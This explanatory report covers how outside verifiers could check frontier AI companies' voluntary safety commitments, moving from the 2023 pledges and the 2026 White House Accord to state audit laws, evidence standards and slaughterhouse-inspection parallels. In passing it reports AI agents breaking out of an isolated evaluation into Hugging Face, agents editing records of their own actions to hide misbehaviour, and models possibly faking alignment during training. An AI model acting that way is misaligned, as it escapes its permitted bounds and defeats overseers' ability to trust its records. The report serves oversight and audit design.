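# What evidence external verifiers need to check compliance with voluntary AI safety commitments

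## What companies have promised and who checks it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a published promise that an AI company makes about its safety conduct without being legally required to. The companies that matter most build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They make largely similar promises to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, guard it against theft, watch how it behaves in use and, in some cases, stop work if the risk grows too large.

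Verifiers are people or bodies outside a company, such as auditors, assessors and evaluators, who check whether it kept such a promise. They need evidence to do this, but almost all of it belongs to the company they are checking.

### From the 2023 commitments to company frameworks

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Other companies joined later, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple had signed. No outside body was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their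 commitments.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. The companies set the thresholds themselves. They also promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing whether the company sticks to its framework, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsiders take part.

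Some companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework days before the summit. A framework typically names some dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, describes how the company will test for them, and lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model has them. The company writes its own framework and can revise it, as Anthropic has done more than once, so a verifier has to establish which version applied on the day in question before checking whether the company followed it.

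Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). The laws prescribe the topics a framework must cover but leave much of the substance to the company, including where a threshold lies and which test counts.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance.

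The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The company will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

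The 2023 companies promised to let independent experts help test their models, whereas the Accord's companies promised to let an outside auditor check whether their own safety processes work. But as Mondaq notes, the text has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, what methods the auditor should use or whether anyone outside the company gets to read the results. The Accord's companies promised to meet and develop standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has a stake in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance.

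The government has since put some dates on the Accord. In early October Trump created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. After its first meeting its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, spoke of "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The dates followed on 3 December, when officials met the signatories again (the list now has SpaceX in xAI's place). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

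- By 31 December 2026 each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

The December account is a press summary and should not be read too closely, but two things in it should concern a verifier. First, the auditor's task in September was to assess whether the controls work, but in the December account it is to "monitor model safety", which a company could satisfy by paying someone to test its models. Second, an auditor who starts on time arrives a month before the company must have any minimum standards for its controls, and may have little to audit against during that month. None of the reported milestones addresses the gaps that Mondaq had listed in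 the autumn.

### Where the law begins to require audits

Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which dates the signing to 7 July, gives the details. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest fine is therefore 0.6% of the revenue threshold.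 The bill also contains rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and the publication of results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the scheme. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the matter being audited. A voluntary upper tier of auditors, called Independent Verification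 Organizations, holds a state credential. Newsom issued an order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

A covered audit examines controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit under the White House Accord would seem to fall outside this definition because the Accord is not a law.

Congress could still undo some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November Trahan proposed a version that would preserve stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The bill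 was still being revised at the start of December. For now, neither state requires frontier companies to let an auditor in, and outside checking depends on voluntary agreements with the companies.

### Who the verifiers are

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best-known are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and investigates incidents, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. The commercial firms come from auditing and consulting, and include Schellman and Accenture, which Anthropic has named as its first embedded evaluator. Governments also have institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier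 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Most of these bodies built their reputations on testing models, which is a different job from checking a company. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true. They use "audit" for work that does both and draws on deep access to non-public information.

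A company might promise to test every new model for biological-weapons knowledge before its own staff start using it. An outside evaluator can ask the model hard biology questions and report how well it answers. This work is useful but often rushed. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a voluntary standard in the field suggests that at least twenty are often necessary. Even with twenty days, an evaluator could not tell from the model's answers whether the company had kept its promise, because the answers don't show whether or when the company ran its own test, whether a manager read the results, or whether engineers had already been using the model for two weeks.

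A verifier might also find that a company followed every step of its procedure, on time and with the right signatures, but used a test so weak that any model would pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to look at the whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally, and argue that rigorous tests of single models cannot support every safety claim a company makes. To check a company's conduct, a verifier needs records and people to interview, as well as access to the model.

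### Records and who holds them

A restaurant is a decent model of the problem. The owner promises to keep the fish fridge below five degrees and to read the thermometer twice a day. A cook writes each reading on a sheet of paper, which is a record. At the end of the week the sheet goes into a drawer in the manager's office, and three months later an inspector asks for it. Custody means who has held the sheet in that time and who could have changed it. Completeness means whether the folder the inspector receives includes every relevant sheet, especially the one for the August weekend when the compressor failed. If the manager instead offers a signed letter stating that the fridge stayed cold all summer, that letter is an attestation, a formal statement in place of evidence that the inspector could check.

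A restaurant's folder of records can mislead an inspector if one sheet is missing, even when every other sheet is genuine and every reading accurate. An inspector who happens to see a repair firm's invoice for the weekend the missing sheet covers will know which sheet to ask for. The invoice helps because it is a record made independently of the restaurant.

AI companies hold many kinds of records, including safety test results, logs of training runs, figures on who used how much computing power, approvals, and minutes of the meetings at which someone decided to release a model. They also hold transcripts from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code. A transcript records the instructions an agent received during a run, its reasoning, its actions and their results. Transcripts are central to how METR proposes to investigate incidents,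 alongside interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is also one of the two groups that documented how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The company makes all of these records, stores them and chooses which ones to show the verifier. Records can be lost or left out at each stage without anyone lying: an engineer turns off logging on an experiment to save storage, a routine clean-up deletes files after thirty days, or a lawyer reads the verifier's request narrowly. In each case, what the verifier receives looks complete, as it would if the company had deliberately removed the records of a bad week. Testing the model does not help much when the promise was about what the company did last spring, because tests only show how the model behaves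 now.

Publishing everything would be unwise. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and some would help an attacker get round a model's safeguards. They propose privileged access for auditors and a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which shows readers how much of a finding depends on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

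## Turning a promise into claims that evidence can settle

Before asking for records, a verifier has to break a company's promise into claims, each a single statement, with a scope and dates, that evidence can show to be true or false. Otherwise, two honest people can read the same records and disagree about whether the company kept its promise to test a model before deployment. One might count a contractor's test of an early version, while the other might expect a test of the finished version before any employee used it.

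*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments that companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, because the text gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers then scored every company separately. Their first scores matched in only 363 of 480 cases, and the researchers attribute the disagreement in large part to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

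### Six questions to ask of a promise

A verifier inside a company can see far more than Wang and colleagues could, and needs narrower claims to make use of it. Six questions will usually produce them:

1. Who has to act? The company may have promised for itself alone, or for its contractors too.
2. What do they have to do? "Test", "restrict" and "monitor" each need a minimum below which the act doesn't count.
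3. Which systems does the promise cover?
4. By what date must the act happen, or over what period?
5. What exceptions did the company allow itself?
6. What would count as a breach?

The verifier should write down what would count as a breach before seeing any records. Afterwards the company will have an explanation for whatever the records contain, and some of these explanations will be good. If no possible record would count as a breach, the records can't show compliance either, and the promise needs to be made more specific before anyone can check it.

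It also helps to specify which promise is being tested. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic and take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months with the same access as an employee. OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, which commits it to much less. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that these agreements satisfy the Accord but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. If he is right, OpenAI has kept one promise but not the other, and a finding that it "kept its word on outside evaluators" would be meaningless without naming the promise.

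### Testing before deployment

The companies that made the 2023 commitments promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The actors are therefore the company and at least one outside team, and a company that used only its own staff broke the promise, however skilled they were. The promise listed risk areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and a model's ability to control other systems by itself.

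The systems covered depend on when the company signed. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful overall than anything in the industry at the time, so a company a year behind its rivals promised to test almost nothing. The September text, as Wang and colleagues point out, applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which meant that even a company behind its rivals had to test each new flagship. Neither version clearly covers an update that changes how a model behaves without making it more powerful overall, so in practice such updates are exempt.

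The deadline for a test promised before deployment also depends on what "deployment" means. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A test in the fifth of those weeks would be on time if "deployment" means public release, but at least four weeks late if it includes use by the company's own engineers.

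A usable version of the promise might read: "Before 15 April, company staff and at least one outside team tested the version of Model X that the company released on 15 April, in every risk area the commitment lists." This sentence contains several claims, and each can be false while the others are true. The testers may have met the deadline but tested an earlier version, or tested the right version but not for radiological threats. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of red-teaming in all the listed areas only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

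The draft claim deliberately leaves out whether anyone read the results before approving the release. The companies promised red-teaming in 2023, but their commitment doesn't cover how managers should use the results. A verifier who finds unread test results should report them but not call them a breach, because the company didn't promise that anyone would read them.

### Protecting model weights

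A test has a deadline, but protecting the weights is continuous, so the verifier has to choose a period to check and decide how long a lapse can last before it breaks the promise. The 2023 text doesn't specify whether it would be a breach if a misconfigured server exposed the weights to all staff for one afternoon. A verifier could test a more specific promise, such as "we will close any unauthorised access within 24 hours of finding it".

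The promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so it doesn't apply to models whose weights the company has published. It should presumably cover every copy of the weights it does apply to, including versions saved partway through training and copies on a cloud provider's machines. Companies will also want an exception for emergencies, when an engineer outside the usual group needs access to repair something. That seems reasonable if the company records who used the exception and why each time.

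A claim about access would test this promise better than whether the weights were stolen. For example, the claim could be "On every day from 1 January to 31 March, only people on the approved list could read the full weights of Model X, on any system where the company kept them." Theft is a poor test because a company can do everything it said and still lose its weights to a capable government, or leave them unprotected for a year without having them stolen.

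### Monitoring internal agents

The White House Accord promises monitoring during training and after release, and a verifier would want written confirmation that this includes the weeks of internal use in between. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* names three areas that outside assessors should cover. It puts the monitoring of internal agents first, ahead of both the agents' security controls and permissions and the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended).

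The word "monitor" is too vague here. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. A company could run monitoring software throughout such a week and truthfully say that it monitors its agents.

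The promise therefore has to become at least three claims. The first is that the monitor received every action of every agent that could reach outside systems. The second is that a named person reviewed each serious alert within a set time, such as four hours. The third is that this person could stop the run without asking the team that wanted it to continue. Exceptions to monitoring need particular care. The Hugging Face break-in started during an internal evaluation, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and a company might well have thought it sensible to exempt isolated test environments.

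The table lists the evidence a verifier would want for claims like these, and what they might have to settle for.

| Claim | Best evidence | Weaker substitute | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff and an outside team tested the released version before release | Dated raw results that identify the model version, checked against the release record and the outside team's own files | The company's published report on the model | Whether the tests were hard enough to find a danger |
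| The tests covered every listed risk area | Test plans and raw results for each area | A summary with one line per area | Abilities that nobody thought to look for, or that the model hid |
| Only approved staff could read the weights | The history of permissions for every place that holds them, plus the verifier's own attempt to get in from an ordinary account | A written security policy or a certificate | Whether an approved person misused a copy |
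| The monitor covered every agent run | The number of runs the computing system started, compared with the number the monitor received | A demonstration of the monitor at work | Runs missing from both counts |
| A person reviewed each serious alert in time | Alert and review times, plus a sample of transcripts that the verifier reads in full | A manager's account of the process | Misconduct that raised no alert |

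### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide which evidence to prefer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, distinguishes the amount of evidence from its quality, which depends on whether it is relevant to the claim and reliable. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than inside it, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. A company's internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them. Employees' answers to an auditor's questions are also evidence, but they are never enough on their own to conclude that a control works.

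The auditors' ranking works well for cash, because an auditor can ask a firm's bank how much money the firm has, and the bank keeps its own records. Outsiders can provide similar evidence for some AI claims. A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power it sold to a customer, and an outside testing team knows which day it received a model. But no outsider knows whether a monitor was running on a given day. For much of what the companies have promised, the kind of evidence that auditors rank highest doesn't exist, so the verifier starts with internal records.

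Direct observation has a different problem, which is that it may not be relevant to the claim being checked. In October 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. This is about as direct as evidence gets, and it is better evidence than any policy document of whether the monitoring was any good. But it is mostly irrelevant to whether OpenAI had the monitor switched on for every agent in the spring. An internal log would be better evidence for that, even though AS 1105 ranks it lower on reliability.

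The ranking rates internal records with good controls as reliable, and this is the part that transfers worst to AI, because an AI agent can sometimes edit the records of its own actions. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical. A verifier checking a transcript has to ask whether the agent could have changed it, as well as the auditor's usual question of which employees could have.

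The reasoning that a model writes out as it works is also hard to classify as evidence. It is an original document in AS 1105's terms, but it is not necessarily a direct view of the model's thinking, because training shapes what a model writes. Four companies gave METR access to raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Under its October 2026 proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, METR would examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a company trained a model until alarming reasoning stopped appearing, the transcripts would be genuine and complete but would reassure the verifier for the wrong reason. It seems safer to treat written reasoning like a statement from an interested party, as strong evidence when it is damaging but much weaker evidence when it is flattering.

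### What public information can settle

Wang and colleagues show how much a verifier can check without any access to the companies. They scored 16 companies using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company got one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed ten months after most of the others, scored lowest with 13%.

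Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because the other five companies each got at most two points out of three, which caps the average at about 21%.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Nvidia, which scored zero on weight security, may have had poor security at the end of 2024, or it may have had good security and withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues note that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and that full openness about security could weaken it.

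A score of one has the opposite weakness, because it rests on the company's own word. Anthropic got a point for an insider-risk programme because it was the only company whose documents mentioned one. Nobody outside the company checked that the programme existed or worked, so the point records only what the field calls an attestation. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped lift the average on that commitment to 92%. Meta got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though the researchers thought its encrypted messaging prevented the detection of abuse.

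So the study measures disclosure and compliance together, and the scores alone can't separate them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may behave better, or they may just publish more. A company with decent but undocumented practices could have raised its score by describing them on its website. Wang and colleagues defend the method by noting that the commitments were public and the companies control what they publish. This is a fair defence of the study as a test of public accountability, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a company broke a commitment.

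The exception is the commitment to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for. A company breaches this commitment by not publishing, so an outsider can come close to proving a breach by searching online. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but OpenAI, the top scorer, got no point for reporting its model's limitations. A failed search is not quite proof, since companies often bury documents deep in their websites or take them down, though the company can answer it by producing the page.

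Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. The verifier would then have much less rewriting to do.

### What the frameworks leave open

The safety frameworks that companies have published since 2023 are longer than the White House commitments but still too vague to check easily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided a good part of the vagueness.

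The low scores are little evidence of how companies behave, since the study assessed documents. Its detailed findings matter more to a verifier. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps, including a pause in development. If a company promises that "we will pause if the model passes this threshold", a verifier can look for the threshold, the test result and the date the work stopped. But a company that promises only that "we may consider pausing" keeps its promise whatever it does, even if it never considers a pause. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them. The vagueness also weakens the law. California can fine a large developer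 up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The frameworks' provisions for checking compliance are also weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Anthropic had gone further than most by promising an outside review roughly once a year, but the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer's job did not include judging whether a test was any good.

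Anthropic's more recent outside reviews have examined substance, which the procedural review left out. Since the start of 2026 the company has published Risk Reports, which set out its own case for how dangerous its models are. METR has published reviews of the sections on automated AI research in the February and August reports, and of the August report's section on misalignment. A verifier still needs the procedural check alongside these reviews.

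Researchers disagree about whether the field is ready to verify claims about risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

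Cotra seems right about claims that a model is safe. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, gives a good example of a difficult one, the claim that no version of a model, at any point in its training, was playing along with the training to pursue a badly misaligned goal of its own. Even if this is true, the evidence is private and the developer can't show it to the public. The claim also covers every saved version of the model, and the methods for detecting such behavior are immature. But verifiers need no new science to check claims like "the company tested this version before 15 April" or "only approved staff could read the weights". Most of the conduct that companies have promised is of this ordinary kind, and verifiers can start on it while researchers debate how to measure the rest.

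### The access these claims require

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) treats the reviewer's sources of information as one of six design choices, and sketches a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. The choice of sources limits what a reviewer can find. A reviewer who reads only documents can establish what the rules were and which approvals were recorded. Interviews add what people say they did. To establish what the systems did, the reviewer needs the logs and transcripts, and preferably a way to search them without going through an employee.

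METR has been more specific, though its aim is to explain bad behaviour by AI agents and only partly to check promises. According to The Decoder's account of its July 2026 proposal, independent investigators of a serious incident should be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents ran, to reconstruct what happened
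- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For a deeper investigation, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

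A verifier of commitments can use some of this list directly. Suppose a company claims that a person reviewed every serious alert within four hours. The transcripts show when the agent misbehaved, and the interviews help establish when somebody noticed. Rerunning the model helps less, since it cannot show what employees did in July. Ablation would hardly help, because the cause of the agent's behaviour has no bearing on whether the company reviewed its alerts on time. It would be much more useful for checking a promise to fix that cause.

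METR's October proposal covers a developer's internal use of AI as a whole rather than single incidents, and has three parts. The part on alignment includes the analysis of internal incidents and the question of suppressed evidence. A second part covers how much AI automation is speeding up the company's own progress. The part on control asks whether the company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. That is a far better question than whether the company monitors its agents, and a company willing to be judged on it could write it into its commitment. At present, a company can monitor its agents as promised even if they could still cause serious harm undetected, and a verifier hired to check only the monitoring promise would have to report that the company had kept it.

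Companies are unlikely to publish evidence of this kind, but some will let a verifier see it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It lists information about computing power and training among the material it considers commercially sensitive. A verifier would need those records first if the company claimed to have paused a training run.

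## Inspecting conduct that is rare or stops when someone is watching

A verifier with enough access can also watch the work. This is most useful for conduct that nobody records, or that people record more favourably than it happened. Slaughterhouse inspectors have done this for decades. They have become good at measuring how workers treat animals on an ordinary day, but have missed serious abuse at sites that had passed inspection.

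### Counting animals instead of checking paperwork

In an American beef plant, a worker stuns each animal with a captive bolt gun, which drives a steel bolt into the skull, before other workers hoist the animal onto a rail and bleed it. If the first shot fails, the animal suffers until someone fires again. In 1996 Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, surveyed plants for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and found that, on average, workers stunned 89.5% of cattle at the first attempt.

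Three years later McDonald's started auditing its suppliers with a numerical scoring system that Grandin had helped to develop. As Grandin (2006) explains in *Progress and challenges in animal handling and slaughter in the U.S*, auditors watch the line and count:

- how many animals the workers stun at the first attempt
- how many are insensible before workers hoist them
- how many vocalise (moo, bellow or squeal) during handling and stunning
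- how many fall down
- how many the workers move with an electric prod.

Auditors score each animal yes or no on each point. Grandin's *Restaurant audits have maintained high standards of stunning and handling* gives the pass marks. In an audit of 100 cattle, workers had to stun at least 95 with one shot and move at least 75 without a prod. All 100 had to be insensible on the rail, and no more than three could vocalise. The industry's guidelines also allowed one in a hundred to fall. *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, also by Grandin, lists banned practices that mean automatic failure whatever the counts.

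The average share of cattle stunned at the first attempt rose from about 90% to 96.2% in 1999, the first year of the audits, and to 98.6% five years later. Plants had a strong reason to improve. According to AVMA's *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*, a supplier that failed could lose McDonald's business for 30 or 60 days, or permanently.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Grandin credits stricter enforcement by USDA inspectors as well as the customers' audits. Pig plants also improved their handling, but their stunning didn't improve, at least at first. Nine of the ten plants in the 1996 survey would have passed the stunning test, and 89% of 19 plants passed in 1999.

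The counts work better than a check of paperwork partly because one number reflects many kinds of fault. *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter* points out that a missed shot can result from a badly maintained gun, an agitated animal or an untrained worker. An auditor of paperwork would have to check the maintenance log, the chute design and the training certificates, and might find them all in order even though workers were still missing shots. Using counts also leaves the plant free to choose how to fix the problem. Many of the fixes were cheap, such as non-slip flooring or a light at the entrance to the restrainer, according to *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19*.

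Counts also leave less room for interpretation. Grandin's *Farm Animal Audits* warns against words like "proper", because handling that one person considers proper might be torture to another. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Observation* gives some support for this. Three human observers and an AI system assessing video agreed almost perfectly on stunning, prod use and falls, but much less on whether handling was "questionable". Wang and colleagues' two scorers had the same trouble with the wording of the White House commitments.

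All of Grandin's figures come from days when an auditor was in the plant, so they may be better than figures from other days would be. Staff don't always hide bad practice, though. During the 1996 survey, workers at one plant paralysed bulls with an electric prod in front of Grandin, even though they knew the survey was for the USDA, because bad practice had become normal there. People only hide what they know an inspector will object to, so workers who learn from an audit what is wrong also learn what to stop doing when the auditor arrives.

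### Abuse at sites that had passed

In the autumn of 2007 an investigator for the Humane Society of the United States secretly filmed workers at the Hallmark/Westland plant in Chino, California, which mostly slaughtered worn-out dairy cows. The film showed them using electric shocks, high-pressure hoses and a forklift to force cows to slaughter when they could not stand. The Humane Society released it on 30 January 2008, and within three weeks the company had recalled about 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest recall in the country.

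The USDA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated how the five government inspectors at the plant had missed the abuse. According to its *Evaluation of FSIS Management Controls Over Pre-Slaughter Activities*, most of the abuse happened during working hours, in areas the inspectors were free to enter. But three of the five had to stay at fixed stations on the slaughter line. The other two, a veterinarian and an inspector who spent about half his time at the processing business next door, had to fit handling checks around many other tasks.

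The inspectors at Hallmark wrote no violation reports on the handling of animals between December 2004 and February 2008, although they admitted to the watchdog that they had seen at least two incidents of active abuse. They had told the workers to stop and thought no report was necessary once the problem was resolved. The veterinarian had also let plant employees fill in the forms for sick animals, which the review called an "honor system".

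A better observer, a specialist veterinarian from the USDA, had visited in December 2005. She or he watched workers drive 100 cattle towards stunning and saw them use an electric prod on 33. The plant would have failed Grandin's standard, which required at least 75 to move without a prod. Although the workers did this in front of the specialist, nobody asked why the USDA's own inspectors at the plant had never reported anything. The specialist came back in May 2007, found that the plant had corrected the faults, and noted no new ones. The Humane Society began filming a few months later.

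USDA OIG concluded that the events at Hallmark were not a systemic failure of inspection. Its staff had visited ten other plants that slaughtered similar cows and had seen no systemic inhumane handling. This is weak evidence. The ten came from a group of 49 large plants that included Hallmark. If five of the other 48 had treated cattle as badly as Hallmark did, and so openly that any visitor would notice, a random sample of ten would still have missed all five about 29% of the time. If workers behaved better in front of visitors, the chance of missing them would have been higher. OIG also acknowledged that violations could happen undetected, since no one watches all areas of a plant all the time.

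A more recent British case involves RSPCA Assured, a certification scheme connected to the animal charity RSPCA, whose label indicates that an animal lived to higher welfare standards. Two Pools Farm, a dairy farm near Bristol, belonged to the scheme and supplied Marks & Spencer. Plant Based News' *Workers 'Hit, Drag, And Swear' At Cows On Award-Winning UK Dairy Farm* reports that campaigners secretly filmed there over three days in November 2025 and counted more than 700 incidents of physical and verbal abuse.

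An M&S inspector happened to visit while the cameras were running. The campaigners say workers hurriedly removed a dead calf shortly beforehand. The inspector stayed for ten minutes without entering a pen or physically examining a calf. Less than a minute after the visit ended, a worker was repeatedly hitting a calf in the face.

Plant Based News is an advocacy outlet, so the replies matter. They appear in a Russian newspaper report, MK's *Над коровами издевались на ферме «золотого стандарта»* (2026), which doesn't name the farm but gives matching details. The owner said that he was shocked, that the workers involved had left, and that the farm had dealt with the matter at the time. The RSPCA said that the farm was a member from 2019 to December 2025, and that it would have suspended the farm immediately if anyone had reported the abuse. A government agency made a surprise visit and found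 that the farm complied with the law, but MK doesn't date the visit. If it came after the workers had left, it is weak evidence of what they did in November.

When M&S first adopted the RSPCA Assured label in 2017, assessors checked 37 farms against 332 standards and found an average of two failures each, a score of over 99%, according to Farmers Weekly's *M&S becomes first supermarket to sell RSPCA Assured milk*. But a farm can meet hundreds of standards on housing, feed and record-keeping while its workers kick calves, because the kicking counts as only one failure among 332, and only if someone sees it.

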